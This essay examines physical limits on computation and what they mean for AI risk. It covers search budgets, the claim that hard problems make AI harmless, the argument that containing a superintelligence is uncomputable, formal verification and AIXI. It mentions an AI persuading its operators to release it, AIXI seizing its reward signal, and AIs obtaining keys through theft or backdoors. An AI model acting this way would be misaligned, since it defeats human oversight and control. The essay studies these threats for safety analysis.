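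"Universal Limits on Computation" considers self-replicating machines that travel outwards at almost the speed of light, convert the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Machines that leave today can go only halfway to the horizon before their beams can no longer get back, so they can reach an eighth of the volume inside it. The expansion of the universe also stretches the returning light, so on average only an eighth of its energy arrives. The energy that reaches home is therefore 1/64 of the total inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

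The horizon also gives off faint radiation at a temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, and keeping anything colder than that takes a constant supply of energy. At that temperature, erasing a bit takes about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. Dividing the available energy by this amount gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bit erasures for the entire future. Machines that computed in place and sent back only their results could perform about a sixth as many, because each would eventually lose contact.

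| Budget | Arithmetic | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W ÷ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second, or 4 × 10⁶³ in a billion years | Machines catch all the light and run at 300 K |
| Earth-mass computer over Earth's history | 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits/s per gram × 6 × 10²⁷ g × 3 × 10¹⁷ s | About 10⁹³ bits processed | All the mass is usable energy, and Bremermann's limit holds |
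| Observable universe so far: speed | 2 × 10⁶⁸ J ÷ ħ × 4.4 × 10¹⁷ s | About 10¹²⁰ operations | All the mass is usable energy, and each operation produces a distinguishable state |
| Observable universe so far: memory | (10¹²⁰)^¾ | About 10⁹⁰ bits | All matter becomes radiation, and gravity stores nothing |
| Accelerating universe, entire future | 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ J ÷ 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ erasures | The cosmological constant is real, and the energy lasts until space is coldest |

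Once the energy and temperature are fixed, no design can exceed either erasure budget, because every erasure takes at least Landauer's minimum energy. The Sun's budget assumes a temperature of 300 K, which is an engineering choice. Krauss and Starkman's temperature is set by the universe, so their budget is the closest in the table to an absolute ceiling. But they apply Landauer's minimum to every bit a computer processes, and reversible steps avoid that minimum, so their figure limits the number of erasures but not the number of operations.

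The two figures for operations are not firm limits, because energy alone does not rule out a design like Jordan's that exceeds them. The memory figure is an upper limit for matter and radiation, provided that gravity adds nothing. All three figures far exceed what is practical today, because nobody knows how to turn a planet into energy and keep control of every particle.

### The dispute over waiting for a colder universe

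Krauss and Starkman's total depends on saving the energy until the very end. At the temperature of today's background radiation, about 3 K, the same 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules would erase only about 10⁹⁰ bits. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that this difference could explain why we see no aliens. Old civilisations may have gathered their resources and be aestivating (sleeping through a hot season). The background temperature falls exponentially and reaches its floor in about 1.4 trillion years, when each joule will be able to erase up to 10³⁰ times as many bits as now. The mass of the Earth could then power more erasures than the whole observable universe could today.

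Without a minimum temperature, there might be no limit. Freeman Dyson proposed in 1979 that a civilisation in a universe that cools forever could think an infinite number of thoughts on a finite store of energy, by thinking more slowly and sleeping for longer each time. With a minimum temperature, every erasure uses at least a minimum amount of energy, so a finite store eventually runs out.

A civilisation also warms itself by computing, and the faster it works, the warmer it gets. Sandberg and colleagues consider one that fills a supercluster, a huge collection of galaxies some 330 million light-years across, and give three totals:

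- If it burns its ordinary matter within 10³³ years, in case protons decay after that, it runs at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K. They give 10⁸⁰ erasures, but this seems to be a slip. Their power of 5.7 × 10²¹ watts over that time comes to 1.8 × 10⁶² joules, and at 7.3 × 10⁻²⁹ joules per erasure the total is about 2.5 × 10⁹⁰.
- At 10⁻⁸ K, on roughly the output of a large power station, it achieves 10⁹³ erasures. They consider this more realistic, because in still colder conditions quantum tunnelling causes most of the errors in stored bits and further cooling does not help.
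- Near 10⁻³⁰ K it achieves 10¹¹⁵, but has to pause for about 10¹⁷ years after each erasure while the heat escapes.

The two larger totals take vastly longer than 10³⁴ years, so they also require matter that lasts that long.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no reason to wait for space to cool. They argue that erasing bits uses up *negentropy*, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of the maximum possible at the same energy. Erasing one bit of memory takes one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of space.

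Their example has two reservoirs at different temperatures. An ideal heat engine runs on the heat flowing from the hot reservoir to the cold one and powers a machine that erases random bits from a memory. The machine transfers the bits' entropy to the cold reservoir as heat. No energy leaves the two reservoirs, and the process stops when they reach the same temperature.

If the reservoirs are identical blocks at 400 K and 100 K, and each takes one joule to warm by one kelvin, they both end at 250 K. Their combined entropy rises by ln(250² ÷ (400 × 100)), or about 0.45 joules per kelvin. Dividing this by k ln 2 gives 4.7 × 10²² erased bits. The background radiation plays no part in this, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting.

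The universe is full of such differences, including stars and cold planets. Bennett and colleagues think Sandberg's group was wrong to treat all of a reservoir's energy as available for work and to assume that its entropy could go only into the background radiation. Sandberg told them they had summarised his argument fairly.

Waiting does allow more computation once everything within reach is at one temperature. The only temperature difference left to exploit is then between that matter and the cooling background. Suppose the two start equal and the background temperature halves ten times. By their formula, a civilisation that waits until the end can erase about 330 times as many bits as one that uses up the difference after every halving, because each early use cools the matter and leaves less heat for later. Even at this stage, the civilisation can put off waiting by trapping some background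 radiation in an insulated container and using it as a new cold reservoir, as long as it has spare matter to build containers from.

According to the reply, a civilisation has no reason to sleep now, because it can work today and still collect most of the far-future gain, provided it never lets waste heat leak into open space. Bennett and colleagues point out that this is an extra incentive to take control of as much matter as possible, including matter with no other use. They also warn that a finite region contains only a finite number of ways for radiation to carry entropy, which might undermine both their model and the original argument. The factor of 10³⁰ is in any case out of reach for anyone acting in the next few billion years, because space will still be near 3 K.

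### Why usable budgets are much smaller

A computer's heat has to escape through its surface, so a large machine can't run every kilogram at full speed, although the budgets for operations assume it can. Earley (2020) works out the effect in *Engines of Parsimony*. Making a computer ten times larger in each dimension gives it a thousand times the volume but only a hundred times the surface. If it erases bits as it computes, it can compute only a hundred times faster, and most of the interior has to sit idle or serve as memory.

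A reversible computer does better, though it still produces some heat. Running it at a finite speed causes a kind of friction, and the heat per step is proportional to the speed, so halving the speed cuts the heat per second to a quarter. A machine ten times wider has ten times as much volume per unit of surface area, so its parts must slow down by a factor of √10, and its total speed rises about 316 times. Earley proves that no design can scale better than this while it keeps running. Perfectly isolating the machine would not be a practical way to avoid this limit. Bennett calculated that shifting gravity from turbulence in nearby stars would scramble a computer made of frictionless billiard balls within a few hundred collisions.

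Heat also limits ordinary chips. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) describes forecasts that heat would soon force 99% of a chip to stay switched off at any moment. It also reports that chips increasingly use more energy to move data than to compute with it.

Moving data also takes time. Light needs about 29 minutes to cross the 300 K shell around the Sun. If each step of a calculation depends on a result from the far side, the shell can do only about 18,000 steps a year, or 2 × 10¹³ in the billion years that would allow 4 × 10⁶³ erasures. The remaining erasures are useful only for work that can be split into parts and run separately. A message takes 326 million years to cross the supercluster. Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations are spread over a region so large that no single computation could have used them all. Even a small machine can have this problem. Lloyd points out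 that a computer with 10²³ bits of memory would need thousands of years to read them all at a trillion bits per second.

The expansion of the universe limits computation further. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* cites physicist Raphael Bousso's estimate that no single experiment could ever access more than about 10¹²² bits. In a simple model, a non-quantum computer could search only about 10⁶¹ of those bits before most of the others receded beyond its horizon.

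Much of the matter within reach may also be useless for computing. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation expanding at 99% of the speed of light could reach 2.3 × 10⁵² kilograms of matter. About 85% of that is dark matter, which they think might serve as fuel but could not hold or process information. Stars make up less than 1% of the total.

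## Exhaustive planning and exhaustive checking

An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 120 steps has 10¹²⁰ possible plans. Even if it could evaluate each plan in one operation, an exhaustive search for a single decision would take 10¹²⁰ operations, which is Lloyd's total for the observable universe so far. Adding one more step to the plan would require ten times as many.

Real planners avoid this by ignoring most of the options. *Heuristic search* uses rules of thumb to decide which options to examine, as Shannon's chess program did. A *learned policy*, usually a trained neural network, picks an action for a situation without comparing plans. Both can miss the best option. A *proof* covers every option without checking each one, because it relies on something they have in common. For example, we can prove that two even numbers always add up to an even number without adding up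 every pair.

### Where enumeration stops

A string of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a machine that can make B checks can search strings of up to log₂ B bits. When B is written as a power of ten, log₂ B is the exponent divided by 0.301. The Sun's output over a billion years could power at most 4 × 10⁶³, or 10⁶³·⁶, bit erasures at 300 K. At one erasure per string, that is enough to search strings of up to 63.6 ÷ 0.301, or 211 bits. The universe's 10¹²⁰ operations raise the limit to 120 ÷ 0.301, or about 399 bits. Krauss and Starkman's limit for the entire future, 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ erasures, also gives 399 bits.

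Large changes in the amount of computation available barely change these limits. Lloyd estimated in 2002 that all the computers ever built had performed at most about 2 × 10³¹ operations, enough to check every 104-bit string. Using the whole universe instead would multiply the operations by 5 × 10⁸⁸ but the string length by less than four. If each check takes a billion operations instead of one, the limit falls by only 30 bits. A reversible machine could exceed the 211-bit limit for the Sun's energy. With one error per ten billion operations, it needs only about one erasure per 300 million operations, which adds 28 bits.

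A quantum computer can search further. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm finds the one right string among N in about √N steps. It starts with a quantum state in which every string has an amplitude of 1/√N. The square of a string's amplitude is the probability that a measurement will produce it. Each step raises the right string's amplitude by up to 2/√N, so after roughly √N steps a measurement will almost certainly give the right answer. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if it can only test strings. With 10¹²⁰ steps, the algorithm could search 10²⁴⁰ strings, which raises the limit from 399 bits to about 797.

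But the steps of Grover's algorithm have to happen one after another. If k machines share the search, each must take √(N/k) steps, for a total of √(kN). The quantum advantage therefore shrinks as machines are added. Machines spread across the universe would have to work separately, because signals between them take too long. If each had taken a trillion steps per second since the Big Bang, they could have searched strings of about 497 bits.

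| Search | Steps | Longest string | Longest plan with ten options per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computers built by 2002 | 2 × 10³¹ | 104 bits | 31 steps |
| The Sun for a billion years, one erasure per check | 4 × 10⁶³ | 211 bits | 63 steps |
| The same, with a reversible machine that erases only to correct errors | 1.2 × 10⁷² | 239 bits | 72 steps |
| The observable universe so far | 10¹²⁰ | 399 bits | 120 steps |
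| The same, with separate quantum machines | 10¹²⁰ | 497 bits | 149 steps |
| The same, as one quantum sequence | 10¹²⁰ | 797 bits | 240 steps |

### The argument that hard problems make AI harmless

Some critics of AI risk find this kind of limit reassuring. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, argued that real-world problems get much harder as they grow, so extra intelligence soon stops helping. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, pointed out that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, and concluded that people who work on such problems need not fear running out of work. Gwern Branwen collects both arguments in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and tries to refute them. In a short form, the sceptic's case has three premises:

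1. Finding the best plan is intractable in the worst case.
2. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would have to find such plans to be dangerous.
3. Without them, it could do only slightly better than people.

If all three are true, physical limits make a superintelligence harmless.

The worst-case claim is correct for exhaustive search and plausible for other methods. Many planning problems are *NP-hard*, which means they are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables makes a logical formula true. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the worst-case time to solve this problem grows exponentially with n. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains the hypothesis for general readers.

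In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) solves formulas made of three-variable clauses in a time whose exponent grows more slowly than n. It also counts all the solutions. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, this does not prove that every NP-hard problem has an efficient solution. The result may also not help with any formula that a computer could hold. All the matter in the universe could store only about 2²⁹⁹ bits, and Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the fastest version of OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

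A famous conjecture about worst-case hardness turned out to be false, but this didn't make practical problems any easier. A problem that is hard in the worst case may also be easy in practice. Branwen cites a 2012 program by Jussi Rintanen that translates planning problems into satisfiability problems. In one test about satellites, the program found a 20-step plan from 989,250 possible actions. Even with only one action per step, there are 8 × 10¹¹⁹ plans of that length, which is very close to the universe's computational budget. The program took 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation.

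The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is also NP-hard. Branwen notes that people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities, which have more than 10³⁸⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible routes. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest.

Settling for a good answer instead of the best one is often the most useful way round a hard problem, but sceptics can now cite a limit on this approach. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture. As *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains, the conjecture implies that for many problems it is NP-hard to guarantee even a slightly better approximation than a standard method does. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum,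 and the proof shows that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard. This limit applies only to guarantees, and a program may do far better on a particular network.

### Whether dangerous plans have to be the best ones

Go is the clearest case against the premise that a dangerous AI would need the best plan. The game has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. Visiting each one would take more than 10⁵⁰ times the computation available in the universe, and perfect play on a full-sized board is still unknown. AlphaGo nevertheless beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016. Its heuristic search examined a tiny fraction of the possible continuations, using one neural network to pick out promising moves and another to estimate who was winning.

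Myhrvold's own example was mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns where certain functions used to study prime numbers equal zero. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the models produced 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. If each character takes eight bits, the universe's entire computing budget is enough to try every text of up to 49 characters, which is less than a line of this page. The models must therefore have found the proof by some method other than enumeration.

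Proofs and board games have exact rules and clear criteria for success, so these successes don't show that an AI could plan equally well in politics or war. But they do show that a huge number of options doesn't guarantee human safety. In a passage that Branwen quotes, Scott Aaronson points out that the limits of complexity theory would apply to human brains as much as to machines. Robots could defeat humanity with imperfect rules of thumb, as long as these were better than the ones people got from evolution.

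An agent can also change a problem it cannot solve. Branwen's example is a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person until someone paints lines or barcodes on the floor.

The remaining premise is that an AI limited in this way could do only slightly better than people. This is true of exhaustive search, since a million times more computing extends the search by only 20 bits. Branwen replies that small advantages can still have large effects, particularly in competition. He compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was about 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. A contest with many stages can thus turn a moderate advantage into near-certain victory.

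The sceptic's argument therefore does not provide general reassurance, but it can still succeed against a particular threat model if the harm depends on solving a problem with no known shortcut.

### Which powers the limit does deny

Encryption is the best example, because its designers deliberately create problems without shortcuts. A randomly chosen 256-bit key is one of 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possibilities. At one bit erasure per key, trying them all at 300 K would take 3.4 × 10⁵⁶ joules, roughly what two billion Suns would yield if all their mass became energy. A reversible machine with one error in ten billion operations could reduce this to about six Suns if it needed only one operation to test a key, but a real test takes thousands. The key is well within the universe's 399 bits, so brute force is possible in principle, but it would take more energy than a few stars could supply.

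Quantum search reduces the task to 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take one machine about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion steps per second. The quantum advantage shrinks as machines share the work, so finishing within a century would require around 10³⁴ machines.

These figures assume that the key is truly random, that the cipher has no mathematical weakness and that the attacker has to guess. Branwen lists methods that, according to Edward Snowden's leaks, the US National Security Agency used instead of guessing, such as intercepting computers in the post to install bugs, stealing keys and putting backdoors into software. A threat model in which an AI gets hold of encrypted secrets survives the limit if the AI can use any of these methods.

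The limit also rules out reliable long-range prediction of chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a million times more accurately would then extend the forecast by about 20 doublings, or 40 days. Extending it by a year would take measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate, far beyond what quantum uncertainty allows. No amount of computing can make up for the missing measurements. A superintelligence therefore cannot foresee every consequence of its actions decades ahead.

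An agent that can keep observing and correcting a chaotic system may still be able to steer it without a long forecast. Small pushes can have large effects in such a system, and John von Neumann hoped that people would learn to control the unstable processes they could not predict.

### The proof that containment is uncomputable

Checking everything an AI might do is infeasible for the same reason as exhaustive planning. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that containing a superintelligence is not just infeasible but uncomputable. The paper defines containment as having a procedure that stops the superintelligence from acting whenever its program would harm people, and lets it act otherwise.

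The proof builds on the halting problem. Suppose a program called Harm could always correctly determine whether running any given program on a given input would harm people. For any program T, we can write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then harms people. The new program causes harm only if T eventually stops, so running Harm on it would show whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every T, so Harm cannot exist.

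This shows only that no checker works for all programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program, and that the state of the world it takes as input may contain any program. Checking the superintelligence would then mean checking every program.

Turing's proof requires unlimited memory, which no physical computer has. A computer with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. If it receives no outside input, each state determines the next, so within 2ᵐ steps the computer either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself forever. A somewhat larger computer could simulate it for that long and check whether it ever reached a state that the designer had marked as harmful. With outside input, a state can have several successors, but the number of states is still finite, so whether the computer can reach a harmful state is decidable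 in principle.

At one operation per state, visiting every state of a 399-bit memory (about 50 bytes) would take all the operations available in the universe. A phone with eight gigabytes of memory has 2 to the power of 64 billion states. Finite memory therefore makes containment computable in principle, but a designer still could not check it by examining every state.

### Why people can still prove things about programs

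Alfonseca and colleagues write that any solution to the harming problem must simulate the program, but an example in their paper suggests otherwise. They discuss busy beavers, small abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. In 2010, Pavel Kropitz found one with six internal states that runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps and then stops. No computer could follow it step by step, but people know it stops because they worked out rules that cover enormous numbers of steps at once.

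Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 machines with five internal states whose behaviour was still unsettled. In 2024, an online collaboration called bbchallenge produced a computer-checked proof that the 1989 record of 47,176,870 steps is the maximum. This settled the five-state problem, but the general problem remains uncomputable.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) makes the same point about AI. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Engineers likewise need to understand only particular programs, which they can write to be easy to check. They could also design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but people choose what to work on for reasons, and the Centre argues that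 a superintelligence need not be different.

Alfonseca and colleagues discuss *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. They reject it for superintelligence because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, and they think a machine that could help with epidemics or climate change would be too general for this method. They conclude that any practical checker must have some error rate, however small.

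That conclusion doesn't account for a checker that lets a program run only if it finds a proof of safety. Such a checker would never approve a harmful program, provided that the proof covered the right property, though it would refuse some safe ones. The theorem rules out a checker that judges every program correctly, but a cautious designer doesn't need one. A checker that requires proof might refuse every useful AI, so its practical value depends on how much people can prove about useful software.

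By October 2026, it was practical to formally verify much more software than a few years earlier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which its Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that these took a few weeks.

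The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. For 239 of these tests, Claude wrote proofs that the compiled program would finish normally, with no crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. A small trusted part of the proof checker Rocq verified every proof. Claude also found and fixed bugs.

There are about 2 to the power of 512 million possible inputs of that size. Testing every possible 50-byte input would use up all the computation available in the universe, so the proofs cover inputs more than a million times longer than exhaustive testing could.

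A proof can cover every input without checking each one because a program handles long inputs by repeating the same few instructions. Suppose a loop copies an input into a block of memory one byte at a time. A proof can show that the write position starts inside the block and that each pass through the loop keeps it there, so the program never writes outside the block, however long the input is. The amount of reasoning depends on the length of the program, not on the number of inputs.

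The designer of a program can make it easier to verify by choosing to give it this kind of regular structure. An attacker trying to guess a key, by contrast, faces a problem that someone else made hard on purpose.

### What a safety proof would have to cover

The proofs apply to a model of a simple machine, with one thread of execution, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical description of Linux. As EconoTimes notes, the proofs do not show that the libraries have no other bugs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) emphasises that a proof covers only its own model and its own statement of what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, find that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about the technique but warns that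 verified systems can still have bugs.

Both limitations are serious for an AI. A proof about the wiring diagram of Bird and Layzell's circuit, for example, would not have shown that the circuit was picking up radio signals. And although a crash is easy to define, nobody has a formal definition of harming people. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the program contains an explicit instruction to harm humans, but a real program would not label harm this way.

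A designer could instead verify the software around the AI, which is much more like an ordinary library. A proof might show, for example, that the AI can send messages only through one channel and that an operator can always close it. Such a proof would be useful, and it needs neither a definition of harm nor an analysis of the AI's own program. But Alfonseca and colleagues point out that even an AI that only answers questions might persuade its operators to release it, and a proof about the channel would not cover what people do after reading the answers.

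## AIXI and its computable versions

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, considers every computable explanation of its observations and compares every possible plan. Early arguments about dangerous AI often used AIXI as an example, and we can use its formula to check which of those arguments require unlimited computation.

### The universal prior

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict data without knowing what produces it. His *universal prior* starts from a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program, and gives a string of data x the probability

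M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. M(x) is also the probability that U's output begins with x when each bit of its program is a fair coin toss.

Suppose the data so far are 0101, and only three programs produce them. A 3-bit program repeats 01 forever, a 5-bit program prints 0101 followed by endless 1s, and a 6-bit program prints 0101 and stops. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64, which add up to 11/64. Dividing each weight by this total gives a 73% chance that the next symbol is 0 and an 18% chance that it is 1. The other 9% is the share of the program that stops, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1.

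### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, combined this prior with planning. AIXI acts in turns. On each turn it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a numerical reward r. If the current turn is k and the last turn it plans for is m, it chooses

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program q that, given the agent's actions as input, would print the observations and rewards received so far, followed by those of one imagined future. This sum is the weight of that future, and the square brackets contain its total reward. Each Σ(or) sums over every observation and reward the environment might send back on one turn. Each max picks the best action for a turn, given what the agent would have seen by then, and "arg max" means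 the action that achieves the maximum.

For example, suppose AIXI has two buttons, has pressed the left one once, and received 4 points. Three programs might describe the buttons:

- A 3-bit program says that neither button ever pays. It predicted 0 points, so AIXI discards it.
- A 4-bit program says that left pays 4 and right pays nothing. Its weight is 1/16.
- A 5-bit program says that left pays 4 and right pays 10. Its weight is 1/32.

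The 4-bit program is now twice as likely as the 5-bit one. If AIXI has one press left, it expects 4 points from the left button and 3.3 from the right, so it presses left. If it has two presses left, pressing left twice earns 8. Pressing right first earns 20 if the 5-bit program is correct, and 4 if it is not, because AIXI then goes back to the left button. The weighted average is 9.3, so AIXI presses right first. It explores without being told to because it counts the value of what it would learn.

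AIXI's predictions also improve quickly. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) reproduces a proof that the expected total of the squared errors in its predicted probabilities never exceeds a fixed limit, however long the agent runs. If a 1,000-bit program can describe the environment, that limit is 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693.

### Why AIXI is uncomputable

Calculating M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will print x. A program that has printed only 010 after a billion steps might be about to print the last 1, or it might be stuck forever. Telling these apart in every case would solve the halting problem. A computer could run all programs side by side and add each one's weight when it prints x. The total would rise towards M(x), but nobody could tell how close it was.

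*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can always compute AIXI's choices. If one could, someone could write an environment that runs this program and compares its choices with the agent's actions. The environment would give no reward while they match, and the maximum reward on every turn after the first mismatch.

This environment is a program, so AIXI gives it some weight w. As AIXI follows its own choices and earns nothing, the reward it expects from continuing eventually falls below w. But the environment is consistent with everything AIXI has observed, so a different action must be worth at least w to AIXI. AIXI would therefore choose differently, which contradicts the assumption that a program computes AIXI's choices.

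*Limit computability* is a weaker standard than computability. A program meets it by repeatedly revising its answer and getting as close as we like to the right one, without ever showing that it has arrived. Leike and Hutter think any ideal of a perfect agent should meet this standard. The original AIXI, which plans over an unlimited future, does not. For some universal machines, it fails even if it only has to come close to the best choice. The exactly optimal version is one or two levels further up a standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems, where each level needs a device that solves the halting problem for the level below.

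One cause is that AIXI may have to determine whether two actions are exactly equal in value, which may be impossible with any finite amount of calculation. The other is that the original definition counts only the rewards in futures that never end. Leike and Hutter define a limit-computable agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best and also counts rewards in futures that end. Hutter says that convergence under this kind of computability is too slow to be of direct practical use.

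AIXI is thus impossible even for a computer with unlimited time and memory, and the physical budget makes no difference.

### How much depends on the universal machine

The universal machine U is in effect a programming language, and a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The choice of U makes little difference to prediction, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that no such limit applies to AIXI, because its beliefs can stop it from gathering the evidence that would correct them.

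Leike and Hutter's main example is the *dogmatic prior*. For any computable rule of behaviour, such as doing nothing, they construct a universal machine that gives, for instance, 99% of the weight to a world that is normal while the agent follows the rule but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. Breaking the rule can then yield at most 1% of the maximum reward, so AIXI obeys as long as it expects more than that from obeying. While it obeys, its observations are the same as in a normal world, so it never finds out that the punishment is imaginary.

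Another of their machines scrambles the agent's actions with a random key before any program reads them, so an AIXI with a fixed lifetime assigns every action the same value. This machine is rather artificial, because every program on it has to be longer in bits than the agent's lifetime is in turns.

These results also mean that the claim "AIXI would seize its reward signal" is not true for every universal machine, because AIXI with a dogmatic prior for a harmless rule would leave the signal alone. The claim needs the added assumption that the agent has learned it can seize the signal and does not strongly believe it would be punished for doing so.

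Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, thinks the result is natural and only a minor problem for AIXI. In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* (2025), he argues that choosing a universal machine means giving the agent some prior knowledge, and that an agent should refuse to explore when it believes exploring is too risky. AIXI still learns to predict the results of its actions, so a designer who knows which mistaken belief to look for could correct it by giving AIXI suitable experience.

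### AIXItl and the 50-byte limit

Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It searches for the best program to act as the agent, among programs at most l bits long that take at most t steps per decision. Along with each action, a program must state how much reward it expects to earn. AIXItl works as follows:

1. It generates every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps the programs that it can prove never overstate their expected reward.
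2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. On each turn, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. If a program has not answered by then, its claim counts as zero.
4. It takes the action recommended by the program with the highest claim.
5. It receives the next observation and reward, and returns to the third step.

The proofs in the first step are essential, because otherwise a useless program could win every turn by promising an enormous reward.

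There are about 2ˡ programs to run, so each decision takes about t × 2ˡ operations. If l is 400, 2ˡ is 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Even with only one operation per program, a single decision would therefore use more than the 10¹²⁰ operations available in the observable universe so far, which is the same 399-bit ceiling that limits any exhaustive search. A 400-bit program is 50 bytes long, the length of about eight words of English. If each program gets a million steps, a computer that performs a trillion operations per second would need these times:

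| Longest program | Operations per decision | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits (2.5 bytes) | 10¹² | 1 second |
| 40 bits (5 bytes) | 10¹⁸ | 13 days |
| 80 bits (10 bytes) | 10³⁰ | 38 billion years |
| 400 bits (50 bytes) | 3 × 10¹²⁶ | 8 × 10¹⁰⁶ years |

Checking the proofs takes even longer. It requires about l² × 2^l operations, where l is the proof length in bits. Hutter expects the proofs to be much longer than the programs. For 1,000-bit proofs, the agent would need roughly 10³⁰⁷ operations before taking its first action.

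Hutter proves that AIXItl claims at least as much reward as any program within the limits that can justify its claims, and that this holds on every turn. AIXItl excludes programs that act well but cannot prove it. Switching programs can also cause problems, because one program may have to continue another's half-finished plan. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) proposes alternatives.

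Hutter's discussion of encryption shows that AIXI could break some widely used ciphers only because it has unlimited computing power. These ciphers are secure because factoring a very large number takes too long. But a program for factoring can be short, and AIXI weights programs by length, ignoring their running time. It would therefore need very little experience to read messages encrypted this way. Hutter notes that AIXItl could do the same in theory, but that no practical amount of setup time would be enough. A threat model that relies on AIXI's ability to break these codes is therefore unsupported when the agent's computing power is bounded.

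### The Monte Carlo version

Veness and colleagues built a version of AIXI that ran on an ordinary server with two quad-core processors and 24 gigabytes of memory. They replaced the two components that make AIXI impossible to run.

The first change replaced the search through all futures with sampling. The largest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent had four possible moves and the game's reply took 24 bits, so each turn had up to 2²⁶ combinations of move and reply. A complete search four turns ahead would have had to consider up to 2¹⁰⁴, or 2 × 10³¹, futures. Lloyd estimated that all the computers built by 2002 had performed about that many operations. While it was learning, the agent instead sampled 500 futures per decision, concentrating on moves that had worked well in earlier samples.

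The second replacement was a weighted mixture of tree-shaped models, used instead of the mixture of all programs. The agent used it to predict each bit from the bits just before it, with more weight on simpler trees. Prediction time grew only in proportion to the number of recent bits used and the number of turns the agent looked ahead.

The same agent learned nine small games, including noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and several mazes. In one game, a tiger was behind one of two doors and a pot of gold was behind the other. The agent could give up some reward to listen for the tiger, but it heard correctly only 85% of the time. The agent matched or beat two other general learning methods in every game where Veness and colleagues compared them.

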